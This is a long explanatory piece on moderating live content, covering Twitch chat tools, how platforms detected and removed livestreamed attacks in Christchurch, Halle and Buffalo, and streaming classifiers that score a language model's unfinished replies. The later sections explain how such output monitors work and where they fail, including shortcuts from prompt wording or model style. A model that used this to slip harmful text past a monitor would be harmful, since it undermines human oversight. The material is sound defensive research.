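Emotes, the small pictures that Twitch viewers post in chat, also make messages hard to check. Many belong to a single channel, and their meaning depends on that channel's jokes. Ansari and colleagues examined two large channels, one political and one for gaming, where more than 80% of the emotes were the channel's own. Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, correctly explained 93 of 100 emotes used across Twitch, but could describe only 23% of the gaming channel's emotes and 20% of the political channel's. People can also use emotes in place of letters to spell out an insult. Kim and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found 196,448 toxic messages of this kind that ordinary text classifiers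 would miss, or 1.3% of 15 million messages.

Ansari and colleagues trained a classifier on messages and emotes from a particular channel, and it was right up to 80% of the time, 13% better than BERT, an older language model. The test was small, with 500 messages per channel, and another classifier had already marked all of them as toxic, so accuracy on ordinary chat could be quite different. Training for each channel also requires labelled examples, which a new or small channel won't have. A channel's moderators produce such examples whenever they remove a message, and Twitch's smart detection is meant to learn from those decisions.

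### Who waits, and for whom

When AutoMod holds a message for a person to review, only that message is delayed, and the rest of the chat continues. If a chat gets 316 messages a minute and a moderator takes 30 seconds to approve a joke, the joke appears after about 158 other messages. The moderator has corrected the false positive, but the joke no longer makes sense. The same delay would hardly matter in a slow chat.

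A general chat delay holds every message for a few seconds, including harmless ones, and moderators have to find the harmful ones in that time. With a 6-second delay, about 32 new messages arrive before the first one appears publicly.

Even at three words each, 316 messages a minute come to about 950 words, roughly four times what an adult can read in that time. One moderator therefore cannot read every message. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Twitch chat gets nicer with AI-powered moderation* (2016) described moderating chats with tens of thousands of users as nearly impossible.

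AutoMod's queue is shorter but can still be a lot of work. In the audit, AutoMod blocked 3% of the harmless tweets and 9% of the harmless social media posts. If it held harmless chat messages at those rates, this room's moderators would have to release 9 to 28 of them every minute, or one every 2 to 7 seconds, in addition to handling any harmful ones. This is a rough estimate, because chat messages are shorter than tweets and many channels use a lower setting than the audit did. It suggests that a busy channel needs at least one person working only on the queue while others watch for messages AutoMod missed.

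These moderators are mostly volunteers. Ansari and colleagues describe them as struggling with the volume of chat while facing harassment themselves, but did not measure how much one person can handle. Twitch doesn't limit the number of moderators a channel can appoint, so a popular streamer can divide the work. Twitch is also introducing an "Apprentice Mod" role limited to minor tasks such as timeouts, which should make it less risky to recruit someone new (Bussey, 2026, *Twitchcon 2026 Recap, Streamer Award Winners, YouTube Hype + GTA VI Streaming Opportunities*). For sudden attacks, a streamer can prepare strict settings in advance and switch them all on at once with Shield Mode.

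Twitch has also planned to test a check that would need no moderator, according to Sportskeeda. It would hold a potentially harmful message and ask the sender to confirm it before posting. The sender would again have to wait, but could end the delay in a second or two, so a false positive would be much less of a nuisance. People who had typed something in anger might reconsider, but anyone who had come to harass the streamer could confirm the message and post it.

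## Detecting and cutting off harmful live video

A moderator can read a chat message in a second or two but has to watch a broadcast to judge it, and no large platform has the staff to watch every stream. Large platforms therefore use signals to decide which streams need attention. Some signals, such as the age of the broadcaster's account, are available before a stream begins. Others come during the stream, from software that analyzes the video and sound or from viewers who report it. A call from the police may come last. The attackers in Christchurch and Halle broadcast their own attacks, and the signals that led to removal came only after the broadcasts had ended.

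### Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo

The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, gave the company's timeline in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views, and no viewer reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, but by then it had about 4,000 views. A user of the message board 8chan had also posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site before Facebook knew about the video.

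On 9 October 2019, an attacker broadcast on Twitch for 35 minutes outside a synagogue in Halle, Germany, while about five people watched. Twitch then generated a recording automatically because of the account's settings. According to a Twitch statement quoted by NDTV, about 2,200 people watched the recording in the 30 minutes before someone flagged it and Twitch removed it. Twitch had not recommended the video to anyone. Citi Newsroom reported that Twitch suspected people were coordinating and sharing the video through other messaging services.

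The third attack, at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022, was also streamed on Twitch. Twitch said at the time that it had ended the stream less than two minutes after the violence began. A viewer or software must therefore have alerted Twitch during the attack. The Washington Post reported that 22 people had watched live and that one copy on another video site drew more than 3 million views.

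| | Christchurch | Halle | Buffalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Facebook | Twitch | Twitch |
| End of the broadcast | After 17 minutes | After 35 minutes | Less than 2 minutes into the attack |
| Live audience | Fewer than 200 views | About 5 people | 22 people |
| First known alert | 12 minutes after the end | About 30 minutes after the end | During the broadcast |
| Spread | About 4,000 views of the original, 1.5 million copies on Facebook in a day | About 2,200 views of the recording, copies on other sites | More than 3 million views of one copy |

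The published reaction times start from different moments. Facebook's "within minutes" starts when the police made contact, so it leaves out the whole broadcast. Fortune (2019) reported that the stream of the Halle attack ran for 35 minutes before Twitch pulled it down, but the recording stayed up for another half hour. Twitch counted its two minutes at Buffalo from the start of the violence, which is a reasonable way to measure a reaction. Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022) and BuzzFeed News both reported that the attacker was live for two minutes, although the stream had started before the attack.

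These figures come mostly from the companies and describe single events, so they can't show how well a detection system works in general. The Buffalo figure is somewhat better supported, because New York's attorney general investigated the platforms' role and obtained internal material from several of them, according to Amsterdam News (2022). Twitch took more than an hour to remove the Halle footage and two minutes to cut the Buffalo stream, but one prompt viewer report of the second stream would be enough to explain the difference.

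Regular transparency reports would be a better source if they gave the typical time between the first harmful frame and when the stream was cut off, but up to 2025 neither YouTube's nor Twitch's did. YouTube reported how many videos it had removed and how many views they had received, without separating live streams from uploads. Twitch reported how many actions it had taken against accounts.

### Who may go live

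A platform can decide before a broadcast whether to allow it. Two months after Christchurch, Facebook introduced a "one strike" rule, which bars people from live broadcasting for a set period, such as 30 days, after their first violation of its most serious rules. Except in extreme cases, Facebook had previously blocked people only if they kept posting forbidden material, according to Good Morning America. The new rule stops known offenders sooner, but it can't stop someone whose first serious violation is broadcasting an attack.

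Platforms also limit live streaming by users who have not broken any rules. Since June 2024, Facebook has required an account to be at least 60 days old and have at least 100 followers before it can go live. In 2025, Instagram introduced a minimum of 1,000 followers, and YouTube raised its minimum age for broadcasting alone from 13 to 16. TikTok requires broadcasters to be at least 18.

The Halle attacker's account was two months old and had hardly been active, according to Engadget's *Germany synagogue shooter livestreamed attack on Twitch (updated)* (2019). It might just have met a minimum account age of 60 days, but a follower requirement would probably have stopped it. Someone who plans an attack for months could get around both rules by collecting followers or taking over an older account. The rules would also keep a bystander with a new account from broadcasting a flood or a police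 beating, which would be over long before the account was two months old.

A milder limit would let new accounts go live but hold back the automatic recording until someone had checked it. In Halle, more than 99% of the views on Twitch came from the recording, and in Christchurch at least 95% of the views on Facebook came after the broadcast. After a broadcast ends, the platform can check the recording as it would any uploaded video. Holding back the recordings would not have stopped live viewers from making copies, but it would have removed the easiest way to watch.

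Platforms have reason to make going live easy because broadcasts bring in viewers. *Behavioural Audit of Livestreaming Services* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that people could set up a stream easily and skip the safety tools before starting. The audit covered a limited set of services at one point in time, so it doesn't describe the whole industry.

### What the pictures can reveal

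A classifier can score frames sampled from a live stream for categories such as nudity or graphic violence. To recognise an action, it may need a sequence of frames, which takes more computing power to process than a single frame.

Facebook already used artificial intelligence to find live videos likely to show suicidal or harmful acts, but the Christchurch video did not trigger it. Rosen blamed a shortage of training examples. Facebook had thousands of examples of nudity and terrorist propaganda, but few of an attack filmed by the attacker, because such events are rare. A shortage of images from the broadcast itself can't have been the reason, since one frame every 2 seconds for 17 minutes gives about 510 images.

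That explanation was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, because current AI models can describe an unfamiliar scene without thousands of labelled examples of it. They still have to decide whether the scene is real, which was the second difficulty Rosen raised. Many shooting games have the same first-person view as a body-worn camera. Thousands of people may be playing such games on a service like Twitch at any moment, and all of those streams are allowed.

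Details such as a health bar, a score or unnaturally smooth movement usually show that a video is of a game, and the broadcaster has normally labelled the stream with the game's name. A classifier could use these signs, but an attacker who knew this could give the stream a false label and lay a health bar or score over the video. If the classifier ignored the signs, it would flag far more games.

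Films and news footage are even harder to judge. Acted scenes are meant to look real, and news footage is real, so moderators may be unable to tell either from an attack by the pictures alone. The decision depends on who is showing the footage and why. AI systems that generate video live can also produce realistic footage of events that never happened. Facebook avoided having to judge who was sharing the Christchurch video and why by banning all copies, including extracts in news reports and posts that condemned the attack. It could do this only after staff had identified the video.

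Operators could respond to the uncertainty by lowering the classifier's threshold and sending more streams to human reviewers. Rosen argued against this, saying that if software flagged thousands of video games, reviewers might miss the one real attack among them and lose the chance to send help. An expert at Witness, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses, told Good Morning America that even with large training sets, detection would produce "a significant number of false positives".

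Frames also contain little evidence before the violence starts. The Halle attacker first talked to the camera and then drove to the synagogue, and a picture of a man driving a car contains nothing for a classifier to flag.

### What a transcript can add

According to Citi Newsroom, the Halle attacker made antisemitic comments to the camera before he set off. A program that transcribed the audio and checked the text for hate speech could have flagged the stream early enough to end it before the attack.

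Twitch now has the first half of such a system. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said that Twitch uses AI to transcribe streams and check whether the content suits particular advertisers. Twitch can then keep a brand's advertisements off streams that don't suit it. The Express Tribune's *Twitch faces criticism after CEO reveals that platform uses AI* (2026) reported that Twitch had not explained which words or topics count against a streamer.

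Clancy was talking about advertising and gave no indication that Twitch uses the transcripts to cut harmful streams. The "over 99% consistency" Clancy mentioned referred to the labels that streamers choose for their own content, not to how accurately the AI reads a transcript. Still, a second check for threats or hatred would cost relatively little, because transcribing speech is the expensive part and the transcripts are already available.

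A check on what streamers say would have to wait for a phrase to finish and for the software to transcribe it, which takes a few seconds. The delay hardly matters when a threat comes minutes before an act. Telling a threat from ordinary speech is a bigger problem, because people playing shooting games often say they are going to kill someone. Game characters say such things too, and the transcript may not separate their voices from the streamer's. Someone reading out a hateful message to condemn it also produces nearly the same text as the person who wrote it.

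A transcript is also useless if the broadcaster says nothing. It works best as a reason to examine the video more closely. For example, a hateful speech in a parked car and footage of the same car driving off are more worrying together than separately.

### Matching copies

Platforms are much better at recognising a video they have already identified. They use hash matching. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), from DCMS, the UK government department responsible for media, describes this as comparing content with a database of known illegal material. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. For pictures, platforms use a kind of hash that changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the image. The software compares each new image's hash with those in the database and treats a close enough resemblance as a match. It can check a video by doing this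 for a series of frames.

Once a video's hash is in the database, the platform can remove copies without human review, because someone has already determined whether the violence is real. But a first broadcast has no entry in the database. A hash system could have worked perfectly during the 17-minute Christchurch broadcast and still found nothing.

After the attack, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload in 24 hours and removed about 300,000 more that had got through. The matching therefore stopped about 80% of the copies Facebook knew about. The true proportion was lower if any copies escaped both checks. Facebook's totals count files, so they don't show how many people watched the 300,000.

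Copies got through because they no longer looked enough like the original. Some people edited the video to defeat the matching. Others pointed a phone at a television or recorded their computer screen, which changed the angle, the colours and the borders of the picture. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. A looser definition of a match would have caught more of them but also blocked more unrelated videos.

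Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which is often still recognizable when someone films a screen playing the video. This doesn't work if someone removes the sound or puts music over it.

Matching is more effective when platforms share their hashes. After Halle, Twitch gave the hash of the video to an industry group so others could look for copies, as The Washington Times (2019) reported. Matching can also catch an old recording broadcast as though it were live, since the platform can compare the incoming frames with the database.

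The Buffalo attack showed that cutting off a stream quickly gives little protection once a viewer has recorded it, because that viewer can upload the copy to a site that doesn't check uploads against known videos. According to BET, the attorney general's report criticised fringe sites where the recording circulated for refusing to moderate it meaningfully. Investigators also found graphic content from the attack or the attacker's written statement on large services, including Facebook and TikTok.

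### Viewers and the police

Viewers can often recognise a real attack when software can't, but a small audience may not include anyone who will report it. Suppose each viewer has a 1% chance of reporting an attack. With five viewers, as in Halle, the platform would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one report. With 200 viewers, the chance would be about 87%, though Facebook received no reports during the Christchurch broadcast.

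That may have been bad luck, or some viewers may have left before the attack began. Others may have approved of the attack. The link on 8chan and the coordinated sharing after Halle suggest that people who sympathise with an attacker can make up much of the early audience, so silence from a small audience of that kind isn't evidence that a stream is harmless.

Platforms can make reporting easier. Ofcom's audit found that reporting took considerable effort on the services it examined. Platforms can also handle reports better. Facebook prioritized reports about videos that were still live, because it might be able to send help. It also prioritized reports about broadcasts that had recently ended, but only if the viewer reported a suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose a different reason, so the report went through a slower procedure. Facebook said afterwards that it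 would reconsider which categories to review quickly.

The police may know about an attack from emergency calls before any viewer tells the platform. They can also confirm that the video is real, so the platform doesn't have to work out whether it comes from a game or a film. In Christchurch, the police got Facebook to remove the video. However, officers dealing with an attack have more urgent things to do than search for a broadcast, and they need to know whom to contact when they find one.

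Under Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on crisis protocols, certain services should have a dedicated channel through which the police can reach them during a crisis. Services covered by the new measures should also have a written crisis response plan. The measures took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. They define a crisis partly by a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content, so they are better suited to the spread of copies of a video than to its first broadcast to five people.

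### From a flag to a cut

After a flag from any of these sources, the platform can warn the broadcaster, send the stream to a reviewer, or cut it immediately and review it afterwards. A warning makes sense for something the broadcaster can correct, such as a film playing on a television in the background. An immediate cut makes most sense when a delay would expose viewers to serious harm and several signals indicate the same problem.

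While a reviewer decides, the platform can limit the damage by blocking new viewers, keeping the stream out of recommendations and turning off the recording. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms should not recommend material that showed signs of being illegal until someone had reviewed it. That could limit the spread of a stream that was becoming popular, but it would have made no difference in Halle, where people shared the video privately and Twitch wasn't recommending it.

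Cutting a stream, unlike deleting a chat message, can also make it harder to help a person in danger. The video may show where the person is, and Facebook says that it has a better chance of getting help to the scene while a broadcast is still live. A platform can hide the stream from the public while its own staff continue to watch, but only if its software can block public viewing without disconnecting the broadcaster's camera, which would cut off the staff too.

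After Christchurch, some people asked Facebook to delay all live video, as television stations do. Rosen rejected the idea. With millions of broadcasts a day, he wrote, a delay would not help, and it would also slow down viewers' reports and any call for help. The second objection is weak in the case of Christchurch, since a ten-second delay would hardly have mattered when the first report took 29 minutes. The first is stronger, because Facebook's software never recognised the harm, so no practical delay would have stopped the broadcast.

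### A broadcast that ran for days

In August 2025 the French streamer Raphaël Graven, known as Jean Pormanove, died near Nice about 12 days into a live broadcast on Kick, a rival of Twitch. For months, the channel had shown other participants humiliating and mistreating him in front of a paying audience. An autopsy found that no other person had caused his death, but the case drew attention to the mistreatment Kick had allowed.

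The French news site Mediapart had described the channel in December 2024, and prosecutors in Nice had begun to investigate, so detection speed mattered little in this case. Kick had the video, the audio and the channel's history. When the police questioned Graven, he denied being a victim and said that the scenes were staged to attract attention and earn money. Real violence was therefore also hard to tell from a performance here, even after longer viewing.

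A platform could have settled the matter by banning broadcasts of degrading treatment, even when the person on screen appears to agree to it. Kick banned the other participants after Graven died, and Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into the company. A faster classifier would have helped only if Kick had been willing to act on what it detected.

### What regulators require

Australia passed a law within three weeks of the Christchurch attack. A service commits an offence if it fails to remove "abhorrent violent material" expeditiously, though the law sets no limit in minutes. It also commits an offence if it learns of such violence taking place in Australia and fails to inform the federal police within a reasonable time. The law covers only recordings and streams made by the perpetrators or people who helped them, so it doesn't cover a bystander's video. Australia's online safety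 regulator, eSafety, can also require internet providers to block access to such material for up to three months to limit the spread of copies.

After the Buffalo shooting, New York officials asked state lawmakers to make it a crime for perpetrators to create videos of their attacks and to penalise people who share them, according to BuzzFeed News. Such a law is unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to die or spend life in prison, but it might deter people from uploading copies, because they have more to lose.

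Ofcom's 2025 proposals dealt more directly with the live broadcast. A service that allows livestreaming would need a system to identify reports of streams that involve a risk of imminent physical harm, and human moderators available at all times to act while the stream was running. These measures would have prevented the delay that Facebook's reporting categories caused, but they depend on someone reporting the stream.

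The UK government put new measures before Parliament on 16 November 2026. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the responsible minister's summary, lists hash matching for terrorist material and bans for people who share child sexual abuse material. It omits the proposals for livestream reports and round-the-clock moderators, so platforms can't assume from it that these have become part of the codes. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, which means January 2027 at the earliest.

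Hash matching for terrorist material should help platforms find copies of footage from the next attack. For the original broadcast, the emerging rules mostly restrict who may go live, and they are meant to protect children. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media services to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, includes Twitch, Kick and YouTube among these services, where broadcasting requires an account.

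Ofcom had proposed to let children continue broadcasting but stop other users from commenting on a child's stream, sending gifts or recording it, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Tightens the Screws on Tech Over Child Safety & Illegal Content*. These restrictions respond to cases in which viewers groomed children or urged them to harm themselves during a broadcast. A classifier that analyzes only the child's video may miss this danger because it comes from the audience.

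The government now plans to restrict livestreaming itself for under-16s. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the restrictions will cover services outside the main social media ban, including gaming sites. They will also apply to 16- and 17-year-olds by default.

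## Training a classifier to judge an unfinished answer

A classifier that moderates live video has to score a scene before the scene ends. A classifier that scores a language model's reply as it is generated has the same difficulty, because many unfinished replies could still turn out either harmless or harmful.

### Two meanings of a score

Suppose a user asks how scam emails from fake banks work. Two possible replies begin with the same words: "These emails work by rushing people. A typical one warns that the account will close in 24 hours and asks the customer to". One reply then explains how to check the sender's address and when to call the bank. The other becomes a complete scam email, with advice on getting it past spam filters.

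Nothing in the shared opening is harmful, so a classifier that judges whether a reply is harmful so far should give the opening a score near 0. Such a classifier can react only once the scam email has started, and by then some of it may have reached the user.

A classifier can instead score how likely the reply is to become harmful. If 5 in 100 replies with this opening become harmful, the right score is 0.05. If the user had asked for help tricking a neighbour out of her password, the score might be 0.9. An operator that stops replies when they reach 0.9 can do so before any harmful text appears. But even if the scores are perfectly accurate, one in ten of the replies it stops at that score would have been harmless.

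Most training data has only one label for each reply. The easiest way to train on prefixes is to copy that label to every prefix of the reply. The same opening, such as one about scam emails, can then be labeled harmless in one training example and harmful in another. With many such examples, the classifier's score for an opening settles near the share of training replies with that opening that were labeled harmful. This score is a crude forecast, and it is accurate only if the training replies resemble those the language model will write in use.

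### Many chances to be wrong

Some tools skip this training. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation software that uses a classifier built for full detection, which means judging only complete replies, and runs it on each prefix as if the prefix were a finished reply. The classifier has not been trained on text that breaks off in the middle. Running it on every prefix also creates many chances for a false alarm, and one is enough to stop a reply.

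If each check of a harmless reply has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the n checks are independent of each other, then:

> chance of a wrongful stop = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An operator who checks a 500-token reply every 16 tokens makes 31 checks. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of stopping a harmless reply is 1 − 0.99^31, or 27%. Checking after every token raises that chance to more than 99%. To keep it at 1% over 500 checks, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

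Real checks are not independent, because two neighbouring prefixes differ by only a few words and a classifier will probably give both the same verdict. The mistakes therefore gather in a small number of replies, often those on sensitive subjects. If all 31 checks always agreed, the chance of a wrongful stop would still be 1%. The real figure lies between 1% and 27%, and an operator has to measure it on whole conversations.

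Li and colleagues measured the effect by training four classifiers on complete replies and then running them on every prefix. Qwen2.5 is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 7B means 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The last column gives the results for their own system, the Streaming Content Monitor, on the same test:

| Model | Harmless replies cleared, judging the whole reply | Harmless replies cleared, judging every prefix | Harmless replies cleared by the monitor |
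|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.9% | 90.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 96.8% | 87.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.2% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 93.3% | 63.2% | 97.7% |

When it judged unfinished replies, the 7B classifier wrongly stopped more than a third of the harmless ones. It did so even under a lenient rule that ignored scores below 0.9 and allowed several high scores before stopping a reply. Li and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the best results.

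The make-up of the test data suggests one reason. Harmful prompts had produced 98.8% of the harmful replies in the dataset, but also 37.5% of the harmless ones. A classifier that ignored the replies and flagged every harmful prompt would therefore catch 98.8% of the harmful replies and clear 62.5% of the harmless ones. The 7B classifier, judging prefixes, caught 98.4% and cleared 63.2%. A classifier would get similar results if it reacted to the subject of the request, which the opening of a reply usually repeats, rather than to what the reply said about that subject. The match could also be a coincidence.

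### The Streaming Content Monitor

To train a classifier on unfinished replies, Li and colleagues needed labels for parts of a reply. They built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with replies, 12,837 of which are harmful replies. Many came from WildGuard, an existing collection. To get more harmful examples, they gave further prompts to an uncensored model, which answers requests that other models refuse. Three moderation tools voted on whether each new reply was harmful.

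A language model then split the replies into sentences and marked the harmful ones. Within each harmful sentence, the researchers labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and words such as "of" and "and" as harmless. They had tried labelling words by having GPT-4o-mini delete the harmful ones from a reply, but judged those labels less reliable.

The monitor has two scorers during training. One scores each token, using the prompt and everything written before that token. The other scores the complete reply. Training adjusts the monitor to reduce a penalty, called a loss, and part of that penalty applies when the two scorers disagree:

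> consistency loss = −log(1 − W + W × T)

W is the score for the whole reply, and T is the highest score of any token in it. When W is 1, meaning the reply is certainly harmful, the loss is at least 2.3 if T is 0.1 or lower, and about 0.1 if T is 0.9. The monitor therefore learns to find at least one harmful token in every harmful reply.

When W is 0, the consistency loss is 0 whatever the tokens score, so the other parts of the training have to prevent false alarms on harmless replies. The results for the 7B monitor fit this pattern. Adding the consistency loss raised the share of harmful replies the monitor caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, but lowered the share of harmless replies it cleared from 99.3% to 97.7%.

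After training, Li and colleagues remove the whole-reply scorer. The token scorer runs alongside the language model and stops the reply once k tokens have scored above a threshold. For the 7B monitor, they set the threshold at 0.7 and k at 4. The four tokens can be anywhere in the reply, so a long harmless answer on a sensitive subject has more chances to reach four than a short one.

The operator can raise k to reduce false alarms. In Li and colleagues' test, as k increased, precision (the share of stopped replies that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful replies that the monitor stopped) fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where wrongful stops are more of a nuisance.

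The 7B monitor cleared 97.7% of harmless replies, more than the 7B classifier that read them in full. But that classifier was a weak baseline, since the 1.5B version cleared 98.2% when it judged complete replies.

### How early is 18%?

On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after the first 18% of its tokens. It stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

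Harmful replies in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. This count starts at the beginning of the reply, not at the first harmful word, so it doesn't give the exposure window. The user could receive 75 words of the scam email if the reply began with it, but none if the harm would have begun at word 200.

The monitor's task may also be easier on this dataset than elsewhere. Its input includes the prompt, and here a harmless prompt almost guarantees a harmless reply. It can't have relied on the prompt alone, or it would have cleared only 62.5% of the harmless replies. But many of the harmless replies to harmful prompts are probably refusals, which are easy to recognise from their first few words. A reply that begins helpfully and turns harmful later is harder to classify.

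The labels are a weak guide to where harm begins. The language model that marked the sentences was told to check first whether the user's request was harmful, and to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones. The word-type rule then labelled every noun in each marked sentence as harmful, even "kitchen" or "Tuesday". A monitor trained on these labels may stop a reply when it reaches a sensitive subject, before it contains anything dangerous.

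The uncensored model may also have made the task easier. It supplied about 5,700 of the 14,064 harmful replies that Li and colleagues collected before filtering, and apparently none of the harmless ones, so a monitor could catch many harmful replies by recognising that model's writing style. Such a model also tends to answer immediately, so its replies are likely to be harmful from the beginning.

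In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested whether a streaming classifier based its judgments on the replies. They first trained a small classifier on 478,532 replies, in which 97.8% of the harmful ones were harmful from the first token. The test used 332 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

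The classifier stopped the harmful reply and let the safe one through in only 13.9% of the pairs. It stopped both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. Its median first alarm on the harmful replies came 40 tokens before the harm began, but it was mostly reacting to the prompt, not foreseeing the harm. In about three quarters of the pairs where it stopped the harmful reply, it also stopped the safe one.

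Lenin and colleagues then generated 106,043 more replies for training. They paired safe and harmful replies to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful ones started with a safe passage. In an early attempt, the safe and harmful replies came from different language models. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the score on public tests barely changed. They suspect that the classifier had partly learned to tell the two models' styles apart, a weakness FineHarm may share.

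The released classifier averages the parameters of the original version and a retrained one. On six public test sets, it raised 912 false alarms, compared with 1,465 for the original. But averaging makes it worse than the retrained version alone at catching harm that starts partway through a reply. In an earlier round, the averaged version caught 47.6% of such cases, while the retrained version caught 72.6% but did worse on the public tests. Public tests don't measure this ability well if most of their harmful replies are harmful from the start.

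### Finding the first harmful token

A more careful way to label a reply is to work out where it becomes harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes doing this for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of safety classifiers.

The "Qwen3Guard Technical Report" describes a way to find the token at which a reply becomes harmful. The process starts with a reply already known to be harmful and cuts it off after each token. Several language models then continue the text from each cut, and the version of Qwen3Guard that checks whole replies judges each full text. A token becomes a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations from that point are judged unsafe or "controversial", a label for material that some operators would allow.

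This test alone would place the boundary too early. If the prompt asks for something dangerous and the models comply, most continuations may be harmful even when the prefix is just "Sure". A large language model therefore judges each candidate prefix as written, with instructions not to predict the rest. The first token that passes both tests marks the boundary. Training treats everything before that token as safe and everything from it onward as harmful.

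The trained classifier scores each token as it arrives, without generating any continuations, and flags the reply only when two tokens in a row look harmful. If mistakes at neighbouring tokens were independent and each had a 1% chance, a given pair would produce a false alarm once in 10,000 times. The real benefit is smaller because neighbouring prefixes are so alike that the classifier tends to make the same mistake on both. The rule filters out a high score on a single word, but it doesn't help when the classifier has misjudged the whole passage.

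To test the timing of the classifier's flags, human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 harmful replies. The classifier first flagged the reply within that sentence in about 86% of cases. It had more trouble with 569 examples that also contained the model's reasoning, the text that many models write before their answer, and detected harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them. The Qwen Team attribute this to the reasoning's informal, unstructured style. An operator that shows users the reasoning should therefore expect them to see more harmful text there than in the answers.

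The Qwen Team also compared the streaming and whole-reply versions using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100. On English replies, the streaming versions scored 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than whole-reply versions of the same size.

The streaming version makes up for this by being faster, because it reads each token only once. A whole-reply classifier rereads the reply from the beginning at every check. If it checks a 512-token reply every 32 tokens, it makes 16 passes and processes 4,352 tokens in total, 8.5 times the length of the reply.

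### Predicting the rest of the reply

StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predict, Don't React*, is a streaming classifier that estimates how harmful the finished reply is likely to be. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a reply, y, the score it should give is:

> V(x, y) = E[ H(x, y + continuation) ]

H is a safety classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the completed reply, and E is the average over the continuations that language models are likely to write. For the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", V should be high if most continuations give instructions, even though the prefix contains none.

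Nobody can calculate an average over every possible continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate it from a sample. Two of Meta's Llama models and two Qwen models each write four continuations of a prefix. The whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard scores all 16, and StreamGuard learns to predict their average score. If 12 continuations score 1 and 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. For the complete reply, the target is the label in the original dataset.

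Copying the final label to every prefix amounts to using a single continuation, the one in the dataset. Kavumba and colleagues contrast their method with Anthropic's training, which uses the final label this way. Sixteen continuations give a less noisy target but take much more computation to generate. StreamGuard generates them only during training. In use, it reads the reply one token at a time and flags it after two harmful predictions in a row, the same rule that Qwen3Guard uses. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the classifiers they tested.

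They compared StreamGuard with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on the 813 harmful replies that the Qwen Team's annotators had marked. A flag counted as on time if it came before the end of the first harmful sentence. To measure false alarms, they used harmless replies from XSTest, a set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. Both classifiers here have 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard is in its strict mode, which treats controversial material as harmful:

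| | Qwen3Guard, streaming | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged on time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Flagged late | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Never flagged | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Harmless XSTest replies flagged | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Average F1 on six sets of replies | 80.4 | 81.9 |

StreamGuard does better because it misses fewer harmful replies. The table doesn't show that it reacts earlier: of the replies each classifier flagged at all, StreamGuard flagged 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard 97.6%.

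The test could hardly have shown an advantage in predicting harm before it appears. In 91% of the examples, the first sentence of the reply is already harmful, which leaves almost no earlier text to predict from. Every example is harmful, so a classifier that stopped all replies at the second token would get a perfect timing score. The XSTest figures rule out anything that crude, but a fair test of prediction would need replies that turn harmful late, mixed with replies that seem about to turn harmful but don't.

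StreamGuard's scores also depend on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only a Llama model, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful replies on time and 5.2% of the harmless XSTest replies. With only a Qwen model, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The Llama continuations may have turned harmful more often, which would train StreamGuard to predict harm earlier. If so, an operator whose own model rarely writes anything harmful would get forecasts that overstate the risk, unless a similar model had generated the continuations.

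The operator can also change what the classifier learns from the 16 continuations. Training on the most harmful one instead of the average raised on-time flags to 95.1%, but also raised false alarms on XSTest to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful one lowered them to 82.5% and 4.1%.

### Reading the model's internal state

StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard read only text, so they work with any language model. An operator that runs its own model can also read the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The model computes these anyway, so a classifier that uses them adds little computation.

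In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier of this kind with 20 million parameters. It keeps a small memory of the evidence so far and updates it after each token. Strong evidence of harm largely replaces the old evidence, while weak evidence changes the memory slowly. This makes Kelp less likely to react to one alarming word.

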